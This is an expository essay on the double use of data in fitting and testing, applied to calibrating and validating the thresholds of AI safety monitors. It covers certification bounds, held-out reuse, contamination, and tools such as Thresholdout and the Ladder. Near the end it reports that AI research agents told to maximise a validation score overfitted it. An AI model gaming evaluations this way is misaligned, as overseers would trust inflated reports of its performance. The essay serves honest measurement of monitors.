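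Suppose the statistician instead keeps taking measurements until her interval excludes zero, and then concludes that the true mean is not zero. With data of this kind, she is certain to reach that point eventually, even if the true mean is zero. Mayo gives her conclusion very low severity, although another statistician who had fixed the sample size in advance could have obtained the same measurements. Many Bayesians disagree, because the decision about when to stop does not change the likelihoods.

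Velikovsky's appeal to collective amnesia fails for a similar reason. He would have attributed amnesia to any culture that kept records but did not mention the catastrophes, whether or not it had suffered any amnesia. Mayo contrasts this with the eclipse of 1919, when astronomers measured how far the Sun bends starlight. One set of photographs from Sobral in Brazil seemed to contradict Einstein, and the astronomers said the Sun's heat had distorted a mirror. They too were explaining away awkward data, but they could analyse the photographs to find out whether the mirror had expanded unevenly. However, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Hudson thinks there were legitimate grounds at the time for questioning the astronomers' explanation.

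Mayo thinks the no-double-use rule owes much of its appeal to an ambiguity about what a procedure guarantees. It might guarantee a good fit whatever the data are, or whether or not the claim is true. A teacher who calculates her class's average test score will get a number that fits the scores, whatever they are, but it doesn't follow that a false average would have fitted them. Giere's argument works only if the guarantee holds even for false claims, but the way the claim was built guarantees only that it will fit the data.

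She also denies that unused data always provide a severe test, as the held-out harmless transcripts in the running example illustrate.

### A desk and twenty comparisons

Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober objected in 2004 that Mayo's criterion could not separate good double use of data from bad. In their example, Marsha, who is very reliable with a tape measure, measures her desk. The nearest mark is 150 centimetres, so she infers that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimetres wide. Because she is so reliable, this ought to count as a severe test.

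Mayo contrasts Marsha with a researcher who compares breast-fed and bottle-fed adolescents on 20 traits. The researcher finds one difference so large that chance alone would produce it only 5% of the time. She reports this difference and leaves out the other 19 comparisons, so her comparison ought not to count as a severe test.

According to Hitchcock and Sober, Mayo's criterion can be read in two ways, and both give a wrong answer. If it concerns whatever hypothesis the procedure would have led to, Marsha fails, because she would have arrived at a width that fitted her measurement however wide the desk was. If it concerns only the hypothesis actually reached, as if it had been chosen in advance, Marsha passes, but so does the researcher, because the calculation leaves out the other 19 comparisons.

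Mayo replies that both readings leave out how often the procedure leads to a *false* hypothesis. Marsha's measurement is reliable because she would have reported about 200 centimetres if the desk were that wide. The researcher's procedure is much less reliable. If none of the 20 differences is real and the comparisons are independent, she will still find at least one statistically significant difference with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. The severity of her test is therefore only about 0.36.

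This seems to answer the objection for these two cases. But Mayo's criterion now depends heavily on how someone describes the procedure, and the right description may be hard to settle for a safety monitor. A developer might say that her procedure was to set a threshold, when she had first compared dozens of probes. Mayo also concedes that in many cases, even fully statistical ones, there is no general way to calculate how often a procedure that shapes a hypothesis from the data will go wrong. Steele and Werndl think Mayo partly talks past Worrall, whose concern is whether evidence supports one general theory over a competing one.

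### Fits that could have failed

Steele and Werndl describe a way to reconcile Worrall with the Bayesians that Gerhard Schurz proposed in 2014. Schurz noticed that in Worrall's examples, such as the fossils and the fringes, the general theory could have fitted any data equally well. A good fit was certain in advance, so it could not make the general theory more probable. If a general theory would have fitted some possible data badly whatever its parameters were, a good fit may support it.

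Schurz therefore redefines use-novelty. On his account, data are use-novel if they bear on the part of a theory's content that goes beyond the data, even if someone also used them to set a parameter.

Steele and Werndl add two qualifications. First, even if a theory has a version that fits each possible data set, some data will support the theory more than others unless its average likelihood is the same for all possible data. Second, support always depends on the theory's rivals, so a fit that could have failed does not favour the theory over a rival that had the same chance of producing that fit.

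Unless scores tie, Rule A is certain to hit its target on the calibration slice, whether the monitor's scores are good or random. The likelihood ratio is therefore exactly 1, and both Bayesians and Mayo would agree with Worrall that hitting the target does not support the monitor.

### Ten transcripts and one threshold

Rule B can fail, even on very little data. Suppose a developer has a finished score and tries it on five harmful and five harmless transcripts. She looks for the threshold with the fewest errors and finds one with all five harmful transcripts above it and all five harmless ones below.

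If no scores tie, the five harmful transcripts can occupy the ten ranks in 10!/(5! × 5!) = 252 ways. If the score is unrelated to harm, all 252 are equally probable. Only one of them allows a threshold without errors, so the probability of this result is 1/252, or about 0.4%. This calculation already accounts for the developer's freedom to put the threshold anywhere, so the ten transcripts that set the threshold also support the score. If the developer would also have accepted a rule that flags low scores, the probability doubles to 1/126.

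Less impressive results are much easier to get by luck:

| Errors at the best threshold | Probability for a useless score |
|---|---|
| None | 1/252, or 0.4% |
| At most one | 10/252, or 4.0% |
| At most two | 45/252, or 17.9% |
| At most three | 120/252, or 47.6% |

Nearly half of all useless scores would therefore appear at least 70% accurate on these ten transcripts. Rule B's accuracy on its own calibration slice is inflated, but it can still be evidence that the monitor works if the developer compares it with the accuracy a useless score would reach after the same threshold search.

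To judge how strongly a perfect result supports the monitor, a Bayesian must compare the useless score with a specific alternative. One alternative is that at some threshold the monitor catches 84% of harmful transcripts and flags 1.8% of harmless ones, as in the running example. If the ten transcripts are independent, that threshold sorts all of them correctly with probability 0.84⁵ × 0.982⁵, or about 0.38. The probability that some threshold does so is at least this high, because another might succeed where this one fails. The likelihood ratio against the useless score is therefore at least 0.38 × 252, or about 96. Someone who considered only these two claims and thought them equally probable beforehand should now be about 99% confident in the better monitor.

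All this assumes that the developer tried only one score. Suppose she tried 100 and kept the one that separated the ten transcripts perfectly. If all 100 were useless and their rankings of the transcripts were independent, at least one would have separated them perfectly with probability 1 − (251/252)¹⁰⁰, or about 33%. On Mayo's account, the severity of the test falls from 0.996 to 0.67.

The Bayesian average also shows the loss. The claim might be that exactly one of the 100 scores works, with each equally likely to be the one, and that a working score always separates these ten transcripts. The developer finds that one score separates them and the other 99 do not. If she had tried only that score, the likelihood ratio favoring a working score over a useless one would have been 252. But under the general claim, that score had only a 1 in 100 chance of being the one that works, so the ratio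 favoring this claim over the claim that none of them works is 252/100, or about 2.5. She would badly overstate her evidence if she still quoted 1/252.

### What remains in dispute

Part of the remaining disagreement is about whether any of this is double use. Steele and Werndl report Worrall's view that in such cases only some of the data fix the parameters and the rest provide the support. A defender of Worrall could say that two of the ten transcripts, the lowest-scoring harmful one and the highest-scoring harmless one, set the threshold, and the other eight test it. But the developer has to rank all ten to find those two. Steele and Werndl object that dividing the data this way can discard information about the parameters. In their view, all the data both fix the parameters and provide support.

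They concede that "double-counting" is a slightly misleading name for this. A Bayesian uses the evidence once, to compare the specific versions, and the comparison of general models follows from that. They also point out that Worrall states his rule for a general theory that people already accept. If accepting a theory means giving it a probability of 1, no evidence could raise that probability, and a Bayesian would have no objection to the rule.

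A more important disagreement is about what the general claim is. In the humidity case, a weaker reading is that human and natural influences both affect humidity to some degree, possibly zero. Willett's team assumed this when they fitted the model, so their fit could not support it. A stronger reading is that the human influence is greater than zero, and the fit did support that. Steele and Werndl think Worrall's rule holds on the weaker reading, but only trivially.

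A developer faces the same choice. Her ten transcripts strongly support the claim that the score is better than useless, but they are weak evidence for the stated rates. A fixed threshold that caught only 55% of harmful transcripts would still catch all five of hers about one time in 20, and one with a 10% false-alarm rate would pass all five harmless transcripts 59% of the time. Mayo similarly argues that the eclipse measurements severely tested what Einstein's theory implied about the bending of light, but not the rest of the theory.

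The choice of rival matters just as much. Suppose that this developer's harmful transcripts all contain a telltale phrase, and that the score responds to the phrase rather than the harm. Such a score would also separate the ten transcripts perfectly, so the likelihood ratio against this rival could be close to 1. Steele and Werndl distinguish evidence that supports a model over a particular rival from evidence that supports it over every alternative. They warn that when scientists are very unsure what the alternatives are, the data may not support a model in this stronger sense.

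## How much support the fitting costs

Climate scientists tune their models to match temperature records, then ask whether the match supports the model. In its fifth assessment report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change held that scientists cannot evaluate a model against a quantity they used to tune it. Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, quote this as the common view and argue that methods of fitting differ more than it allows for. Statisticians usually ask how much the fitting has inflated a result, and for many methods they can calculate the answer.

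Hitchcock and Sober give a philosophical version of this view in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*. Observations contain random error, so even a true theory will rarely match them perfectly. If a theory matches them better than a true one would, it has overfitted, meaning that it has fitted some of the error, which will be different next time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hitchcock and Sober think we needn't worry about overfitting if the theorist built her theory without the data. But they suggest that fitting a theory to data is a bad method only if the theorist does nothing to guard against overfitting. Steele and Werndl add that, with such a guard, it may even be better to include the data used for fitting when assessing the theory.

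### The gap between old data and new

Suppose someone measures a rod n times and estimates its length by the average. Each measurement equals the true length plus an independent error with mean zero and variance σ². The mean squared distance between a new measurement and the average is σ² + σ²/n, because both contain independent errors. For the original measurements it is σ² − σ²/n, which is smaller by 2σ²/n because the average was computed from them.

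In linear regression, every fitted parameter adds the same amount. For k parameters and n data points, the expected squared errors are:

Error on the fitted data = σ²(1 − k/n)

Error on new data = σ²(1 + k/n)

Gap = 2kσ²/n

These formulas assume that the model has the right form, that the errors are independent with the same variance, and that the new data have the same inputs as the old.

The gap is 0.4% of σ² with one parameter and 500 points, but half of σ² with 1,000 parameters and 4,000 points. A probe can easily have 1,000 weights, and Shire and Kim trained each of theirs on 4,000 prompts. If there are as many parameters as points, the error on the fitted data is normally zero whatever the data are. Developers therefore penalise large weights, which reduces overfitting, and judge the probe on other prompts. A monitor's threshold is a single number, so fitting it should cause far less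 overfitting than fitting the weights.

### Akaike's penalty

The statistician Hirotugu Akaike turned this gap into a rule for choosing between models. Let L be the likelihood of the best-fitting version of a model. If the errors are normally distributed with a known variance σ², then −2 ln L is the sum of the squared misses divided by σ², plus a constant. The gap for a single point is 2kσ²/n, so the gap for the whole sum is 2kσ², and dividing by σ² leaves 2k. Akaike's criterion adds this amount back:

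AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

The model with the lower AIC is expected to predict better. An extra parameter is therefore worth including only if it multiplies the maximum likelihood by more than e, or about 2.7.

Steele and Werndl explain the penalty by comparing two ways to test a model fitted to n points. One measures its fit to n new points, and the other measures its fit to the same n points again. The second measurement is too favourable on average because the model was fitted to those points. They interpret the penalty as a correction for this difference.

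The simple count assigns one data point to each parameter, so fitting k parameters uses up k of the n points and leaves the rest untouched. Akaike's criterion instead uses all n points for both fitting and evaluation, then corrects the total with a penalty of 2k. For small samples, statisticians add a further 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1) to the penalty. For a model with three parameters, this raises the penalty from 6 to 18 if there are six data points, but only to 6.05 if there are 500.

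### Leaving out one point at a time

Cross-validation estimates a model's error on new data without a formula for the penalty. In leave-one-out cross-validation, the modeller fits the model to all the points but one and measures its error on that point. She repeats this for every point and averages the errors.

Steele and Werndl illustrate the method with six points and two models, z = ax + c plus error and z = ax + by + c plus error. They print a z value of 199 for two of the points, but the averages they report are correct only if both values are 190, so the table uses 190.

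| x | y | z | Model with x: miss after fitting all six | Model with x: miss when left out | Model with x and y: miss after fitting all six | Model with x and y: miss when left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 190 | 12.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 27.8 |
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 4.7 | 8.0 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 210 | 7.1 | 8.6 | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| 200 | 100 | 410 | 9.4 | 26.7 | 9.1 | 26.7 |
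| 100 | 200 | 190 | 12.9 | 15.7 | 10.9 | 32.0 |
| **Average** | | | **8.6** | **13.8** | **8.5** | **19.0** |

The larger model fits the six points slightly better but does much worse on points left out of the fit. When it is fitted to every row but the last, it becomes z = 1.96x + 0.12y + 2, which predicts 222 for the last row instead of 190. Akaike's criterion also favours the smaller model. On the scale that Steele and Werndl use, the smaller model scores 3.65 for fit and the larger 3.64, but the penalty is 0.67 for the smaller and 1.50 for the larger. This agreement is to be expected, since leaving points out and Akaike's criterion give approximately the same estimates when there are many data points.

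Each round of cross-validation obeys the no-double-use rule, because the modeller tests the fitted model on a point she did not use to fit it. Over all six rounds, however, she uses every point five times for fitting and once for testing. She also fits the winning model to all six points, but only after she has chosen it. Steele and Werndl conclude that novelty can matter for testing without the rule being true. They allow that someone might see this as a refinement of Worrall's position.

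Strictly, cross-validation tests the modeller's procedure for producing equations rather than her final equation. Leave-one-out tests equations fitted to five points, while the final equation is fitted to six. If she held back half of the data, she would measure how well the procedure works with the other half, which is probably worse than it works with all of it. This bias is not always a drawback. Steele and Werndl explain that as data accumulate, a nearly unbiased version of cross-validation tends to pick the model that predicts best, while a biased one can be better at picking the true model; usually no version does both.

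Leave-one-out cross-validation is useless for a threshold set by rule A. Suppose the developer leaves out one of her 500 harmless calibration transcripts, sets the threshold at the fifth-highest of the other 499 scores, and checks whether the omitted transcript raises an alarm. If she repeats this for every transcript and no scores tie, the five highest-scoring transcripts will raise alarms and the other 495 won't. She would count five alarms with any monitor and any 500 transcripts.

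### What a search for the best threshold costs

Rule B's accuracy on its own calibration slice is inflated, and for a useless score the inflation has an exact formula. Suppose that the slice has n harmful and n harmless transcripts, that they are independent and that no scores tie. The true accuracy is 50% at any threshold, but the accuracy at the best threshold on the slice is higher on average by

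(4ⁿ/C(2n, n) − 1) / 4n

Here C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. On average, a useless score appears 65% accurate with five transcripts of each kind, 56% with 50, and 52% with 500. The inflation is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so it shrinks more slowly than the gap in regression. Even so, fewer than 1% of useless scores would appear 55% accurate on a slice with 500 of each kind. If a developer found 90% accuracy on such a slice, the threshold search could not explain it.

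### A guarantee that works for any distribution of scores

Akaike's criterion needs a model that gives the data a likelihood, which rule A doesn't have. But statisticians can still calculate how far a threshold's true false-alarm rate may be from its target, even if they don't know how the scores are distributed.

Suppose that m harmless cases are independent and come from one distribution, and that no scores tie. The developer decides on a rank r in advance and puts the threshold at the r-th largest score. For each case, let u be the probability that a new harmless case would score higher. Since each case is a random draw from the same distribution, its u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A higher score means a smaller u, so the true false-alarm rate q at the threshold is the r-th smallest of m random numbers. It is at most x exactly when at least r of those numbers are at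 most x:

Pr(q ≤ x) = 1 − Σ C(m, j) xʲ (1 − x)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summing over j from 0 to r − 1

This is the Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution. Its mean is r/(m + 1), which for the fifth-highest of 500 scores is 5/501, as exchangeability also implies. The sum also gives the probability that an unlucky slice leads to a false-alarm rate above x. To certify a false-alarm rate of at most α with confidence 1 − δ, the developer needs the sum to be at most δ when x = α.

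The safest choice is the highest score in the slice, where r = 1. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)ᵐ, so she needs

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, this requires at least 29 cases for a 10% limit, 59 for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. With fewer cases, the false-alarm rate could exceed the limit too often even with the threshold set at the highest score in the slice.

Gao ran into this problem with a web-browsing agent. The calibration data had only 23 independent harmless units, too few for even a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor raised no alarms. Gao points out that the resulting false-alarm rate of zero is not a success.

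Gao raises an alarm only when a score is strictly above the threshold, so the guarantee holds even when scores are tied, though it may be stricter than necessary. If a score equal to the threshold also triggered an alarm, the true rate could exceed the certified limit.

### The threshold that 500 transcripts can certify

In the running example, the developer had 500 harmless calibration transcripts and a 1% target. If they are independent, the formula gives these results for the five highest scores:

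| Threshold at | Average true false-alarm rate | True rate is below this with 95% confidence | Chance that the true rate is above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.20% | 0.60% | 0.7% |
| Second-highest | 0.40% | 0.95% | 4.0% |
| Third-highest | 0.60% | 1.25% | 12.3% |
| Fourth-highest | 0.80% | 1.54% | 26.4% |
| Fifth-highest | 1.00% | 1.82% | 44.0% |

The developer used the fifth-highest score. The true rate with this choice averages 1%, but 44% of developers who did the same would get a true rate above 1%. To certify a true rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence, she has to use the second-highest score. She would need 913 transcripts to certify the fifth-highest. More data reduce the uncertainty even when the rank rises in proportion. The 95% upper limit on the true rate is 1.57% at the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores and 1.24% at the fiftieth-highest of 5,000.

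Certification requires a higher threshold, which misses more harmful cases. One of Gao's monitors predicts whether a language model will refuse a request. With 372 negative calibration cases and a 10% limit on false alarms, its certified threshold is the 28th-highest score, while the threshold without certification is about the 37th. On the test data, the certified threshold caught 77.8% of the positive cases with 8.7% false alarms. The uncertified threshold caught 81.3%, 3.5 percentage points more, but with 11.4% false alarms.

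### A looser bound for every threshold at once

The guarantee covers only a rank that the developer has fixed in advance. If she wants to look at the scores and then pick any threshold she likes, she can use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no threshold has a true false-alarm rate more than ε above its rate on the slice, where

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

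For 500 cases and 95% confidence, ε is 5.5 percentage points, so a threshold that flags 1% of the slice could have a true rate as high as 6.5%, compared with 1.82% from the Beta distribution. With this inequality, 500 cases are too few to certify even a 5% limit, and a 1% limit needs at least 14,979 cases instead of 299.

The bound is loose because it allows the same margin for every threshold. At a threshold that flags half of all harmless cases, the flag rate on a slice of 500 has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. At a threshold that flags 1%, the standard deviation is only 0.4 points, but the margin is the same.

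The inequality is more useful for rule B. Suppose that on a slice with 500 harmless and 500 harmful transcripts, a developer finds a threshold with 1.8% false alarms and 84% detection. She wants both rates to be within the margin, so she allows a 2.5% risk of error for each, which raises the margin to 6.1 points. She can then be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 7.9% and the detection rate is at least 77.9%. This result is useful even though she chose the threshold on the same transcripts and held none out, but under a strict reading of the no-double-use rule she could not count it in the monitor's favour.

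### Nine alarms among 500

The developer in the running example does have a held-out part, and the monitor flagged nine of its 500 harmless transcripts, or 1.8%. If the transcripts are independent draws from one distribution, the exact 95% confidence interval for the threshold's true false-alarm rate is 0.8% to 3.4%.

If the true alarm rate were exactly 1%, nine or more alarms would occur in only 6.7% of cases. But calibration did not fix the true rate at the 1% target, since the calibration slice may have been unrepresentative by chance. The right comparison is the beta-binomial distribution, which averages the binomial probabilities over all the rates the threshold might have, here distributed as Beta(5, 496).

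Counting ranks among all 1,000 harmless transcripts gives the same answer. The held-out part has nine or more alarms exactly when at least nine of its scores are above the fifth-highest calibration score, which means that at most four of the 13 highest-scoring transcripts come from the calibration slice. If every ordering is equally likely, each of the 13 has about an even chance of coming from either half, so about one random split in eight gives nine or more alarms. It would take 12 alarms to bring the probability below 5%. Gao uses the same kind of check to find out whether a certified threshold has been moved to a different kind of data.

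The developer can also combine the two halves to estimate the false-alarm rate. Before she opens the held-out part, her threshold's false-alarm rate has the distribution Beta(5, 496), which comes from the random drawing of the slice, not from a prior opinion. After nine alarms in 500, Bayes' theorem updates it to Beta(14, 987). This is the distribution for the fourteenth-highest of 1,000 scores, which is where her threshold ranks in the combined list. Its mean is 1.4%, and its central 95% runs from about 0.8% to 2.2%. The probability that the true rate is above 1% has risen from 44% to about 87%, so if 1% is a firm limit, she should raise the threshold.

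The 500 transcripts used to set the threshold are as useful for estimating its false-alarm rate as the 500 held-out transcripts. The interval for that rate extends to 3.4% with the held-out half alone, but only to 2.2% with both halves. The calculation would be the same for a monitor that gave random scores, so a defender of Worrall could accept it and still deny that the calibration half supports the monitor.

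The developer could have used all 1,000 harmless transcripts for calibration, as Steele and Werndl say model-selection theory recommends. She could then certify the fifth-highest of the 1,000 scores at 1%, with an average true rate of 0.5% instead of the 0.4% she gets from the second-highest of 500. The gain is small, and she would have no harmless transcripts left to check whether new cases behave like the old ones. She would also have to plan this in advance, because the certificate doesn't account for a change of plan after a disappointing result.

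### What the harmful transcripts add

None of these certificates involves a harmful transcript. Gao separates three ways a monitor can fail. There may be too few calibration cases to certify a threshold, every certified threshold may catch too few harmful cases, or new cases may differ from the calibration cases. More calibration data can solve only the first problem.

The detection rate of 84% needs no correction for fitting, because rule A did not use the 1,000 harmful transcripts. If those transcripts are independent, the 95% interval runs from about 82% to 86%. A useless score would have a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate, which would give only 34 detections even at the false-alarm rate's upper limit of 3.4%. The 84% applies to a threshold at the fifth-highest calibration score. The certified threshold is higher, at the second-highest score, so the developer would have to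 count the detections again, and the rate would probably be lower.

All these intervals and certificates depend on the cases being independent draws from one distribution. Steele and Werndl assume the same for cross-validation and Akaike's criterion. But the developer's 500 calibration transcripts come from only 20 harmless templates. If transcripts from the same template always got nearly the same score, she would have closer to 20 independent cases than 500, and 20 is too few to certify even a 10% limit.

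## Whether the held-out part was really unused

The developer in the running example opened her held-out part once, after she had finished the monitor. Even if a developer keeps every held-out case out of the threshold calculation, those cases can still shape the monitor if she looks at the results and changes it in response. On Worrall's account, a layer or a judge's prompt chosen that way is a fitted parameter, and so is a decision to stop improving the monitor based on those results.

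### Routes from the held-out part into the monitor

Developers probably most often use the held-out part by testing a monitor on it, changing the monitor and testing again. For example, a developer tests a probe on layer 12, and it catches 79% of the held-out attacks. She moves it to layer 16, where it catches 84%, and reports the 84%.

The threshold can be misused in the same way. A developer disappointed by the nine false alarms in the running example could raise the threshold until only five were left, and report a false-alarm rate of 1.0%. She would then have applied rule A to the held-out part, so the 1.0% would not be a test result. Trying several thresholds on the held-out part and reporting the one with the best-looking pair of rates is less blatant but no better.

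Near-duplicates cause trouble even if nobody peeks. Two transcripts that differ only in a name or a date can land on opposite sides of a random split. If the developer also trained the monitor's weights on this benchmark, it may catch a held-out attack because it closely resembles a training example. Imagine that 400 of the 1,000 harmful held-out transcripts have a near copy in the training data. The monitor catches 390 of these and 450 of the other 600. The total is 840, exactly as in the running example, but the detection rate on unfamiliar attacks is only 75%. Shire and Kim let no text appear in more than one role, which rules out exact copies, though a check for identical text would miss a paraphrase. (Transcripts that merely share a template are a milder case of the same dependence.)

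The held-out part may also have leaked before the benchmark was split. Many monitors are language models or use the activations of one, and the company that trained the underlying model may have included the benchmark in its training data. A random split does not prevent this, since the leak can cover both parts. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) covers 20 benchmarks and reports that some base models, the starting point for further training, reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were not in their input. Giving no credit for the leaked items substantially lowered some models' scores and changed their ranking. It is unclear how much such a leak would help a monitor. A model may have memorised an attack without memorising that it is an attack, although the web page that listed it probably called it one.

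*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes contamination from what it calls biased overtraining on the evaluated tasks. A monitor's developer could do something similar by generating thousands of synthetic attacks in the style of a benchmark she plans to report results on. Her training data would contain no held-out text, but it would still reflect her knowledge of the test.

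Finally, a team may test each new version on the same held-out part, keeping the changes that helped and dropping the rest. After a year of this, the team has used the held-out cases dozens of times to decide what to keep in the current version, even though nobody has trained on them.

### The best of twenty

How much can selection alone inflate a result? Take twenty monitors, each with a true detection rate of 80%, and test them all on the same 200 harmful cases. By chance, each result will differ from 80%, with a standard deviation of

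√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 2.8 percentage points

The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. So if the monitors' errors are independent, the best of them should score about 85%. A developer who reports this figure accurately describes how one monitor did on these 200 cases but overstates its true detection rate by about five points.

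She removes the excess by testing the winner on 200 new harmful cases from the same source. Since these cases played no part in the choice, the expected result is 80%. Any single result will still vary by a few points, but it is as likely to be too low as too high.

The excess grows slowly with the number of monitors and shrinks as the test gets larger. The best of five would show about 83%, and the best of 100 about 87%. With 2,000 harmful cases instead of 200, the best of twenty would show just under 82%.

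False-alarm rates are more vulnerable because they are so low. If twenty monitors each have a true false-alarm rate of 1% and the developer tests them on 500 harmless cases, the lowest count will average 1.4 alarms, compared with an average of five across all twenty. If she picks the monitor with the lowest count, she would report a rate of about 0.3%, and an operator who planned for that figure would have to review more than three times as many false alarms as expected.

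The calculation is too pessimistic for most real cases, for two reasons. First, monitors built by one team tend to miss the same attacks. If the correlation between their results is 0.75, the five-point excess falls by half. Second, real monitors differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. If the true detection rates had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, the best of twenty monitors would appear about 7.5 points better than average, and about half of that lead would remain on a fresh test.

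Selecting the best monitor also weakens the guarantee on its detection rate if there are no fresh cases, but the developer can calculate by how much if she fixed the list of monitors in advance. If the selected monitor caught 170 of the 200, the 95% lower limit on its detection rate is about 80% before any correction for selection. Correcting for twenty monitors, by dividing the permitted error among them, lowers the limit to about 76%. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, point out that this kind of correction no longer works once earlier results influence what the analyst tests next. That applies to a developer who designs monitor 4 after looking at the attacks that monitor 3 missed, because her list was not fixed in advance.

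### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues showed how much reusing a holdout can inflate a score, even when the data contain nothing to find. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, and split them evenly into a training set and a holdout. A hypothetical analyst kept only the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in both, then combined the 500 best into a simple vote. Any classifier's true accuracy on random labels is 50%, but this one scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout. They add that cross-validation would not have prevented this, because the analyst would still have used the same data to check the attributes and to test the final classifier.

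Their remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout. She can do whatever she likes with the training data, but she can only put questions to the holdout through the program. For a monitor, a question might be what share of harmful cases it catches. The program then works as follows:

1. It calculates the answer on the training data and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a tolerance, say four points, it returns the training figure.
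3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

The program also adds random noise to the tolerance. If a monitor catches 86% of the training cases and 84% of the holdout cases, the program will normally return 86%, and the developer learns only that her training figure roughly matches the holdout figure. If the next version catches 93% and 83%, the program will return a figure close to 83%, and she will have used one unit of her budget. The noise keeps any answer from depending much on a single holdout case, so she cannot tailor the monitor to individual cases.

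The proof guarantees that, with a probability chosen in advance, every answer lies within a chosen margin of the true value until the budget runs out. It assumes the holdout consists of independent draws from one distribution. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows more slowly than the square of that size.

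The theorem's constants are so large that 100 questions, with a budget of ten, a margin of five points and 95% confidence, require about 55 million holdout cases. Its authors did not intend the constants for direct use. They ran Thresholdout on the random data with much less noise and a holdout of 10,000, and it prevented the overfitting. Anyone using it on a safety benchmark with 1,000 harmful transcripts would have to rely on experiments like this one rather than on the proof.

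### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, solved an easier problem that arises in machine-learning competitions. Teams submit predictions repeatedly, and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. The organiser therefore needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far, not for every submission.

Their mechanism stores the lowest error rate so far and a step size. It computes each new submission's error rate on the hidden data. If the new rate is lower than the stored rate by more than the step, the mechanism rounds it to a multiple of the step, then stores and publishes the result. Otherwise it publishes the old rate again. With a stored error rate of 16% and a step of two points, the mechanism would publish 16% again for a monitor that errs on 15% of cases. For one that errs on 13.4%, it would store and publish 14%.

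Since an error rate cannot fall below zero, a step of two points allows at most about fifty improvements, however many submissions there are. All other replies repeat what the developer already knew. This limits what she can learn about the hidden cases, and Blum and Hardt prove that with a suitable step the published rate is, with high probability, within a margin of the true best that is proportional to

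(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

for k submissions and n hidden cases. The guarantee holds even if she designs every submission in the light of all the earlier replies. It does not cover the scores of submissions that failed to improve on the best.

The error of an ordinary leaderboard, which publishes every score almost exactly, can grow with √(k/n) for k submissions and n hidden labels. Blum and Hardt demonstrate this with an attack in which a competitor submits random guesses, keeps those that scored above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 4,000 hidden labels and 1,000 random submissions, the vote should appear about 61% accurate, although it has learned nothing that would help on new cases. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition through the Ladder, their leaderboard algorithm. The ranking hardly changed, and the competition had already shown little overfitting.

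### When reuse does little harm

That result is typical. Researchers have built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks that thousands of teams had reused for years. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) recounts that accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. The drop was mostly because the new images were somewhat different, and the models kept their ranking.

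Fregonara and colleagues then measured the harm directly. In each run they trained 30 versions of a model with randomly chosen settings, picked one by its accuracy on validation data and one by its accuracy on the test data, and compared the two on the test data. They trained 36,000 models in total across five benchmarks. Picking on the test data inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CIFAR-10, and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on MRPC, a much smaller benchmark about recognising paraphrases. Nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs showed no inflation, almost always because both methods had picked the same version. The rankings barely changed. When the team retested the CIFAR-10 choices on 2,000 new images, the advantage of picking on the test data could no longer be distinguished from noise, which is consistent with the best-of-twenty calculation.

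They conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on test data as long as they disclose it. This seems too relaxed for safety monitors. A ranking stays the same if every model's score rises by the same amount, but an operator needs the rate itself. Monitor benchmarks also tend to be closer in size to MRPC than to CIFAR-10. They caution that random search is a weak way to exploit a test set, and that their experiment covers one search, not years of accumulated reuse. Still, an inflation of one or two points could not make a useless monitor catch 84% of attacks at a false-alarm rate near 1%.

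There are several explanations for why the damage is so small. One is that models are similar, so a developer tries fewer really different things. Blum and Hardt suggest another, that developers who react only to clear improvements are in effect running the Ladder by hand. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) suggest that successful strategies can be described in a few words, which can hold little information about the quirks of a particular test set.

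Bertran and colleagues tested this on AI agents that do machine-learning research. One agent improved a model by trial and error on validation data, and a fresh agent then tried to reproduce the result from a summary of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). Across eight datasets, it largely succeeded. In another experiment, the first agent learned only whether each attempt had beaten its best so far, and it did at least as well as with full scores. But when agents had access to the validation data and were told to maximise the validation result above all else, they overfitted. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on data the agents had never used. These gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short summary. The harm from reuse therefore depends heavily on the developer's aim, and a company with a product to launch may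 not be neutral.

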